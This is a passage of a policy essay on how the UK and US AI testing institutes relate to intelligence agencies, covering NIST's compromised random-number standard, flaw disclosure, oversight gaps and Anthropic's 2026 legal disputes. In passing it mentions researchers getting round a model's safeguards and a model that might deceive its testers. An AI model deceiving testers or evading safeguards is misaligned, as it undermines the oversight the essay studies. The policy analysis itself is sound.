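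In its reply, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It put another $6 million into cryptography, began to revise its agreement with the NSA, and planned an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its own procedures. It did not take up Rivest's proposal to question the NSA about existing standards.

Publishing comments would have helped with the dispute over bias, which was technical and mostly public. It would have helped less with Johnson's email, which concerned something the NSA didn't want people to discuss at all. More in-house experts would have helped with both, if their managers supported them when they rejected the NSA's advice.

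The compromised generator damaged trust in NIST more broadly. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) described credibility and neutrality as among NIST's main assets and reported that both were in doubt. People also became suspicious of 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures, because the NSA had chosen the starting values used to generate them. NIST knew of no attack on the curves but still had to re-examine them.

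### The NSA's better advice on DES

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, had consulted the NSA in the 1970s about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977. DES scrambled data using lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM wouldn't fully explain how it had chosen them, and many people suspected a back door.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack on ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences change. Comparing the two messages in a pair cancels out the secret key at the entrance to each of the cipher's lookup tables, which can expose patterns that eventually reveal the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, because breaking it required more than 1,200 terabytes of chosen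 messages, which was impractical.

Coppersmith (1994), *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, written by one of the cipher's designers, explains that IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built the DES substitution tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack to other countries.

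Accounts differ on how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith describes the defence as IBM's work, done with technical advice from the agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. An internal NSA history, quoted in the digital library SolarSPELL, gives the agency a larger role in strengthening the S-boxes.

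According to the same history, the NSA also pushed for a shorter key. It wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them all had 1/256 as much work as with a 64-bit key. A 48-bit key would have reduced the work by a factor of 65,536. Lipner notes that short keys suited the hardware of the time, but Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut. By the mid-1990s, it was practical to try every 56-bit key.

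The NSA's advice on DES was consistent with wanting a cipher that could resist clever attacks but not a key search by a sufficiently large computer, which the agency was more likely than most attackers to have. Outsiders were wrong to suspect the S-boxes but right to object to the short key, so always accepting or always rejecting the NSA's advice would have been a mistake on one of them. Outsiders could estimate how long a key search would take, but they could not judge the S-boxes without knowing the secret attack.

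### What this means for AI testing

If CAISI endorses NSA advice it can't check, it lends the NSA its reputation, as NIST did in 2006. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 carries this risk. Dual_EC_DRBG was at least public, so two Microsoft researchers could find the flaw and publicize it. Outsiders can't examine a secret test in this way, and NIST's consulting role could make the test look more independent than it is.

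The comparison is limited because a hidden number can stay hidden indefinitely, while other institutes can test the same AI model themselves and may notice if the NSA's result is badly wrong.

A safeguard would be a closer parallel. Suppose the NSA gave CAISI a list of hacking techniques that models should refuse to help with, and CAISI recommended it to every developer. The NSA might leave out a technique that it used itself, and CAISI would need enough expertise to notice the gap. Anthropic's nuclear filter could have similar gaps, but the National Nuclear Security Administration had no obvious reason to want them, whereas the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computers.

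Checking such advice costs money, and the extra $6 million NIST found for cryptography after the scandal is roughly half of CAISI's 2026 budget. If CAISI lacks the staff or clearances to examine a test, it can still describe the result as the NSA's judgement and decline to endorse it. AISI avoided the problem with Zero Energy by running the tests itself and leaving the public advice to the NCSC.

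## Civil liberties and the widening of the institutes' work

AISI runs its own tests, but ministers decide what it tests for, and no statute limits their choice. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he needed no vote in Parliament to drop bias and freedom of speech from its work or to add the criminal misuse team with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, immigration and MI5.

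### The new remit and its critics

Rishi Sunak founded the institute to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Other parts of the department would deal with bias, through AI assurance work and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months.

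The claim about priorities is only partly right. Fortune (2025) noted that AISI had explicitly addressed societal problems, such as AI's potential to manipulate public opinion. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, thought the renaming changed little because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. AISI also kept some of its social research, and later in 2025 its researchers published an experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants on how chatbots change political opinions. Bias did lose its place in the better-funded programme, however, since AISI has £66 million a year and the Fairness Innovation Challenge had roughly half a million pounds to award.

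Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Dudfield argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, it would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

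Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Frontier models have security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this, but feared that superficial testing would give military AI a "clean chit" too early, and wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

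The Home Office's part in the new work strengthens Birtwistle's objection. In 2020 the department dropped a program for sorting visa applications after campaigners argued that it discriminated by nationality. If the department now asks AISI whether an AI tool for spotting criminals works, a proper answer has to include whether the tool wrongly picks out some groups more than others. Under Kyle's division of labour, a different team handles that part of the question.

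The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* interpreted the new remit too narrowly, as covering only harms with a clear perpetrator. In his statement, Kyle also mentioned risks from the models themselves, and AISI's directors later warned the Prime Minister about those risks.

By July 2025 the criminal misuse team was hiring. It divided its work into risk modelling, technical research and interventions, but hadn't decided what the interventions would be, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. They could include privately telling a developer about a weak filter, or a system that reports users to the police, which the published remit doesn't rule out.

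Ties to intelligence agencies create further risks for people who have done nothing wrong. Agencies could obtain users' conversations, keep software flaws secret for use in their own attacks, use testers' skills to build weapons or surveillance tools, and classify ordinary findings.

### Users' conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and developers store much of it. Testers don't need this data, because they write their own prompts. The danger to privacy comes from reports shared alongside the tests, like the logs of the hypothetical customer in Ohio, and from the working relationship itself. An NSA analyst who calls a company every week about suspicious accounts can easily ask for a little more information about its users.

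Something similar happened with telephone companies after 11 September 2001, when several helped the NSA collect communications without court orders under a secret programme called Stellarwind. Congress gave parts of the programme a legal basis in 2008 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The resulting law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the NSA, the FBI and others collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. When one of those foreigners corresponds with an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and analysts can later search for that American by name or email address.

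The FBI has admitted improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. It made more than 57,000 searches for Americans' information in 2023. The number fell to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by a third to 7,413 in 2025.

Section 702 also lets officials compel American technology companies to help. Congress widened the definition of those companies in 2024, so it could plausibly cover a chatbot's developer, but the government hasn't said whether it reads the law that way. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a renewal on 17 March 2026 extended the power to March 2027. The court ruling behind the renewal was still secret in late November, and EPIC had sued for its release.

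No public evidence shows that an agency has obtained AI users' conversations through AISI or CAISI. Agencies can use Section 702 without any civilian institute, so cutting the institutes' ties to them wouldn't stop them from seeking conversations that way. The institutes can at least avoid giving agencies another way to get them. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration tested their nuclear filter on artificial prompts, so government weapons experts never had to read real users' questions.

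### Software flaws kept for attack

An agency that learns of an unknown software flaw from a model test can report it to the software's maker or keep it secret for use in its own attacks. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Its charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (November 2017), gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity.

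The process has four steps:

1. An agency submits any flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known, as the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains. The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies on a review board. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).
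3. Members weigh the number of people at risk, and the chance that someone else will find the flaw, against its value for spying or police work. They try to agree, and vote if they can't.
4. If they choose disclosure, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If they keep the flaw, they reconsider it later.

CAISI's parent department has a vote on the board, which gives civilian testers a formal way to argue for disclosure. But the charter allows for agreements with private or foreign partners that restrict what the government does with a flaw. CAISI tests models under this kind of agreement, so a flaw it finds might never reach the board.

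This route has the best evidence of harm, although the known cases didn't involve AI. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published the charter amid anger over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and attackers had then used around the world. One of those tools exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread through British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

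Outsiders can't tell whether the process has worked better since. Congress now requires annual figures, and ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of those had first come up in earlier years, so the government had held them for some time. ODNI didn't know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the document also omits the number kept secret. Officials used to say that they disclosed over 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The published figures would be the same whether the government still disclosed 90% of new flaws and kept about three, or disclosed only half and kept 29.

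The process is also easy for any administration to change because, as one critic said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), "This is policy not law."

With AI, the choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret comes up more often. One Firefox update fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had helped to find, according to The CyberWire. Many were probably minor, but a board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year can't debate hundreds from a single program. A secret flaw should also lose its value faster, because other people's models can find it. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, which anyone can download, to discover new flaws. If the NSA keeps a flaw that a leading American model found, it should expect foreign attackers to have it within months, which is a strong reason to disclose by default.

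The security company Rapid7 wants the government to update the process for AI. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, wants disclosure coordinated nationally and internationally, according to Schneier (2026) in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Under either proposal, some of the agencies involved would still have a conflict of interest because they want to use the flaws.

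### From testing to building

To find out how well a model can hack, testers write software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. That software becomes an attack tool if someone points it at a real network, as AISI accidentally showed in its July 2026 incident.

The same applies to surveillance. To test whether a stalker could use a model to identify a stranger from a few holiday photographs, the criminal misuse team would collect photographs, find the prompts that work best and measure the success rate. The Home Office could then give the same prompts to police who wanted to identify people at a demonstration. American fusion centres made a similar shift, from looking for terrorists to watching lawful protest, without any new technology.

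No public evidence shows that AISI's or CAISI's test methods have been used in a weapon or a surveillance system. The NSA probably wouldn't need them, since it has far more staff than both institutes and already uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Home affairs departments and police forces have fewer AI specialists, so borrowed methods would help them more. AISI's link with the Home Office has attracted less attention than its link with GCHQ, but it therefore matters at least as much for civil liberties.

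Anthropic's insistence on contract terms against domestic mass surveillance shows that one major developer takes the possibility seriously.

### Secrecy about ordinary findings

If an institute's report on a model contains one line from a classified intercept, the whole report must carry that classification until someone removes the line. Americans who gain access to sensitive compartmented information also agree to submit related writing for official review before they publish it, and this duty continues after they leave the job. A CAISI scientist who reads a few intelligence reports on foreign hackers could therefore need permission ten years later to publish a paper on AI and hacking, and some scientists in that position will decide not to write one.

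Secrecy is the default under Executive Order 14409. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. Outsiders also cannot use freedom of information requests to get the benchmark's criteria or results. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

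Congress's intelligence committees can demand classified briefings, and members can ask GAO to investigate whether or not the order mentions GAO. But those checks depend on someone knowing what to ask. A requirement to publish a yearly summary would give the public, and the many members of Congress outside the intelligence committees, a starting point for questions.

CAISI's silence on American models since June is the clearest sign that secrecy has spread to ordinary findings. Political decisions seem to have mattered more than contact with intelligence agencies, because the White House ordered the silence and AISI has kept publishing alongside the NCSC.

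### Who can see an institute's work

Britain and the US have strong watchdogs for intelligence agencies and ordinary ones for civilian departments. Information that moves between the two can end up overseen by neither kind of watchdog.

| Overseer | What it covers | What it can see of an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | GCHQ, MI5, MI6 and some related offices | What AISI gives those agencies |
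| Commons science committee (UK) | AISI's parent department | AISI's budget, staff and unclassified work |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Interception, hacking and other surveillance powers | Little, unless AISI's work involves those powers |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal (UK) | Complaints about unlawful surveillance | Evidence relevant to a complaint |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | What CAISI gives those agencies |
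| Science and commerce committees of Congress | The Commerce Department | CAISI's budget, staff and unclassified work |
| Inspectors general (US) | One department or agency each | Commerce's can examine CAISI, and the NSA's can examine the NSA's side |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Privacy in counterterrorism programmes | Probably nothing about cyber or weapons testing |

The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine MPs and peers who can read secret documents, has complained in several annual reports that ministers put security work in ordinary departments without extending the committee's remit to cover it. AISI fits that pattern. Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute, but a minister's updates cannot replace oversight by a committee with access to the files.

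The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office must approve the most intrusive warrants and inspects how agencies use them. If GCHQ wanted the conversations of a British chatbot user, the commissioner's office would normally see the application. The office also reviews how GCHQ decides which software flaws to keep secret. But an inspector who reads a hacking warrant may not learn that the method came from an AISI test.

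The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear secret evidence and order agencies to destroy data. In 2015 it ruled that GCHQ's access to communications intercepted by the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed the rules governing that access. The tribunal can therefore identify problems in intelligence sharing between allies, but only after someone complains, and people rarely know that an agency has read their messages.

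American oversight has weakened since 2025. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office, including the one for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a "politically motivated purge" of the NSA's leadership in 2025. Officials who saw their superiors dismissed for political reasons may be less willing to refuse an improper request. The Brennan Center calls Congress "missing in action" on AI oversight.

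The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in the worst condition. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. One of those removed was Edward Felten, the computer scientist who had thought it highly likely that the NSA planted a back door in NIST's random-number standard. Another, Travis LeBlanc, told Hendrix that the board can't conduct business at the board level without a quorum.

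A judge ruled the dismissals of Felten and LeBlanc illegal in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling on 1 July. The Supreme Court has since decided that presidents may freely dismiss members of independent agencies, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. That decision makes their case much harder to win. The case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them.

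The board's staff still write reports, under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. Their April 2026 report praised Section 702 and suggested that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, dismissed it as "a BethCLOB report". Another staff report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking rigour. None of the board's work listed there concerns the testing of AI models. Congress created the board to review counterterrorism, so even with a full membership it might struggle to justify an inquiry into the NSA's benchmark.

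### Can cleared scientists restrain an agency?

Supporters of fusion can reply that a civilian scientist with access to classified discussions is more useful than an outside critic. If an NSA official said that a model was too dangerous to release, or that a flaw was too obscure for anyone else to find, a cleared expert from CAISI could check the claim and dispute it if it was wrong. Without civilians present, only the NSA's own staff and other agencies with similar interests would judge its case.

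The argument is somewhat persuasive, and the flaw-disclosure board relies on the same idea. But NIST's experience in 2006 shows that the civilians need expertise and support. John Kelsey asked the right question about the NSA's random-number generator and got a worrying answer, but NIST adopted the generator anyway.

A cleared scientist also has few options after losing an argument. The law protects complaints to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but a scientist who takes classified information to the press risks prison. An agency can withdraw a clearance too, and American courts have generally refused to review its reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Scientists will find it easier to object if the civilian institute pays and promotes them, and if their director has promised to take disputes to ministers or Congress.

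### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most direct safeguard would be for AISI and CAISI to write into their agreements that agencies may use test results, and unprotected copies of models, only for defence. Developers would probably welcome this limit. But the same result serves both defence and offence. An analyst defending British companies who reads how a model broke into a network can't forget it when planning an operation abroad. British law would also let GCHQ reuse the information for its other functions. A written log of every transfer would at least give an inspector a record to check.

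Annual public summaries would reduce secrecy without revealing methods or targets. An institute could report how many models it had tested, how many previously unknown flaws the tests had found, how many of those flaws the makers had been told about, and how many user accounts it had passed to an agency. ODNI gave the flattering figure of 39 without the number it should be compared with. To prevent such omissions, Congress or Parliament would have to specify which numbers to publish rather than leave the choice to the agency.

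Separate teams would make misuse harder. People who test models would not work on hacking operations or police tools, and would wait a year or two before moving to a job that involved either. This safeguard has the biggest drawback, because the main benefit of fusion comes from people who know both sides. A strict wall could recreate the misunderstandings that hampered the FBI in August 2001. It would make more sense to separate testers from the people who build attack tools, but let testers talk to analysts who study foreign hackers.

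A deadline for disclosing software flaws would work better than a promise to disclose them. An institute could report every flaw it finds in testing to the software's maker within, say, 14 days, unless the review board votes to stop it. The NSA would then have to persuade the board to keep a flaw secret, whereas now a flaw may stay secret simply because nobody raises the matter. Agencies could still claim exceptions, and makers who receive hundreds of reports may not fix the flaws in time.

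Some reformers want to repair the existing oversight bodies first. In *Guardrails for Democracy*, Starr (2026) calls on Congress to reinforce independent oversight, and the Brennan Center notes that Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. A new authority could have cleared staff, a duty to publish and no interest in offensive hacking. But after the Supreme Court's decision, a president could probably dismiss its leaders as easily as Trump dismissed Felten.

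## Anthropic's disputes with the US government and the candour of developers

AISI and CAISI learn about many failures only because a developer chooses to mention them. Candour is a developer's willingness to tell government about dangers and failures it could have kept to itself. A developer may be less candid with an institute that works with agencies able to punish the developer, buy its product or use that product to spy. Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 gave other companies good reasons for caution, but there is no public evidence that any company has told an institute less as a result.

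### When it pays to disclose

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can report it or keep quiet. Reporting it brings expert help and removes the risk of being caught hiding it, but it also creates a risk that someone in government will use the report against the company. On a simple calculation, the developer should disclose when:

value of help + (chance of being caught hiding × cost of being caught) > (chance that disclosure backfires × cost if it does)

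In this example, which uses invented figures, a company is deciding whether to report a flaw to the institute. The institute's help is worth $20 million, but a backfire, such as a ban on sales, would cost $500 million. If the institute is independent and the company sees a 2% chance of a backfire, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company reports the flaw. If the institute has close ties to other agencies and the company puts the chance at 6%, the expected loss is $30 million, so it keeps quiet. If there is also a 10% chance that someone else will reveal the flaw, and being caught would cost $150 million, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $15 million. Avoiding that cost raises the benefit of reporting to $35 million, which is more than the $30 million expected loss, so the company reports the flaw.

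Ties to agencies can also make the help more valuable, since cleared experts can offer advice that nobody else can. But a company that opposes domestic surveillance might not want to tell an agency how well its model identifies people, even if it would lose no money by doing so.

No company can estimate these probabilities well, so one public punishment could change many companies' behaviour, even if the punishment had little to do with disclosure.

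### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the military had it.

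In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He said Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of its models, including their "failure modes". The dispute was partly about values and also involved a supplier telling a customer where its product might fail.

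On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept his terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

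Anthropic told the California court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" overall in 2026. The orders also affected agencies that worked with the company on safety. The National Nuclear Security Administration, its partner on the nuclear filter, paused work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. Offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. It is unclear whether any of this interrupted work on the filter or CAISI's tests.

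If a punishment on this scale raised the cost of a backfire in the invented example from $500 million to $2 billion, even a 2% chance of one would mean an expected loss of $40 million, enough to keep the company quiet. But the Pentagon didn't punish Anthropic for reporting a danger to CAISI. Another developer could conclude that it can report dangers safely as long as it accepts the Pentagon's terms and keeps its disagreements out of the press.

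The four-page risk assessment behind the designation is more worrying for candour. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote it, although the department's rules give that job to its intelligence under secretary. He counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned" the use of Claude in a military operation. His evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software contractor. Amodei had already told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

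Michael is now building the system through which AI companies are supposed to warn the president's AI task force about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. Those companies can read the court's ruling, which describes how he responded to an awkward question.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the orders challenged there, and on 27 August she ruled against most of them. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond. The law she considered concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage military systems, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

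The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by 2–1, the opposite result to Lin's, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's contract terms and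 not to its speech.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)) and exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026)). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

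Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't justify Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

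The appeals judges' view of AI itself matters more for candour. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". She and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together justify treating it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that reasoning, a developer that tells CAISI its model behaves erratically could be supplying evidence for its own exclusion. A cautious lawyer would raise that possibility, although there is no sign that the Pentagon has used a CAISI report this way.

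### The NSA remained a customer

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, continued working with Anthropic after the designation, according to Insurance Journal. By mid-April, news reports cited by the California court indicated that the NSA was deploying Mythos. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model before letting anyone outside the company use it. It later gave government partners access and spent its own money helping to secure critical software.

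This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that a punished company stops talking. Weeks after the president called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", Anthropic was helping his officials understand its most dangerous model. But Lin's March order had already suspended the government-wide ban, though not the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law. Anthropic also had a strong interest in showing that the government needed the company.

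When a company warns that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, it also advertises the model's capability to customers. It gains no such benefit from reporting that its staff ignored an alarm, that a safeguard failed for a month or that a model deceived its testers. Candour about embarrassing failures would be better evidence of trust, but the public record contains much less of it.

### The Fable 5 restriction

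In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order, an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before applied export controls to AI models and access to them in this way. It did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

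The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Anthropic therefore couldn't have protected itself by keeping quiet about the flaw. In the invented example's terms, the episode raised the chance of being caught hiding a flaw, which is a reason to report flaws early.

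It also gave companies a reason to say less. If Anthropic had found the flaw first and told CAISI, export officials in the same department might have acted on the report, or CAISI might have helped fix the flaw before the launch and the ban might never have happened. A company deciding whether to report its next flaw cannot know which outcome is more likely.

Selected government organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before the department lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is odd wording given that the government says it doesn't license models. Pressure of this kind can increase disclosure without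 making a company more candid, because the company may hand over everything on the agreed list and volunteer nothing else.

Some people suspected that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the restriction, though the Brennan Center notes that the administration's allies denied it. The suspicion alone could affect candour, because other developers will wonder whether a dispute with one department could change how other departments treat them.

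### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in the autumn that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, as Axios first reported. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and compel senior executives to answer questions. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's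 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

The subpoenas make it riskier to hide a failure, because the FTC can compare what a company promised its customers with what its engineers knew. They also make it riskier to write frankly, because the FTC can demand an engineer's blunt memo to CAISI. The company's lawyers may therefore want to rewrite the memo or have the engineer telephone instead. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, had warned clients in June that information they gave the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws might later be subpoenaed.

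Consumer protection has little to do with intelligence, so the FTC could have this effect even if CAISI had no contact with the NSA. But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force that wants early warnings from companies, so a developer that reports a breach to the task force is telling the head of the agency that is investigating it.

### Why companies still cooperate

The disputes didn't stop cooperation between AI companies and the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, two months after the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic and OpenAI reported alarming progress on breaking encryption from the summer onwards, and by December AI companies were working with the NSA against foreign spies.

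Companies have reasons to cooperate besides trust:

- **Contracts.** In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. A company that wants such work has to maintain relations with the agencies.
- **Access to secret work.** The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company can't buy this from anyone else.
- **Protection from theft.** The NSA may know that foreign spies are after a model before its developer does.
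- **Fear of refusing.** The Brennan Center points out that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's blessing.

The same motives can discourage candour about particular facts. A company bidding for a military contract wants the Pentagon to know that its model is capable, but may not want to disclose how often the model ignores instructions. Signing an agreement is evidence that a company expects to gain from the relationship as a whole, but doesn't show that it reports every failure to CAISI.

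Foreign developers have less to gain. Ropes & Gray warns that handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A French company, for example, might trust CAISI's scientists and still refuse to share its model because of the NSA.

### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation has tried to solve a similar problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

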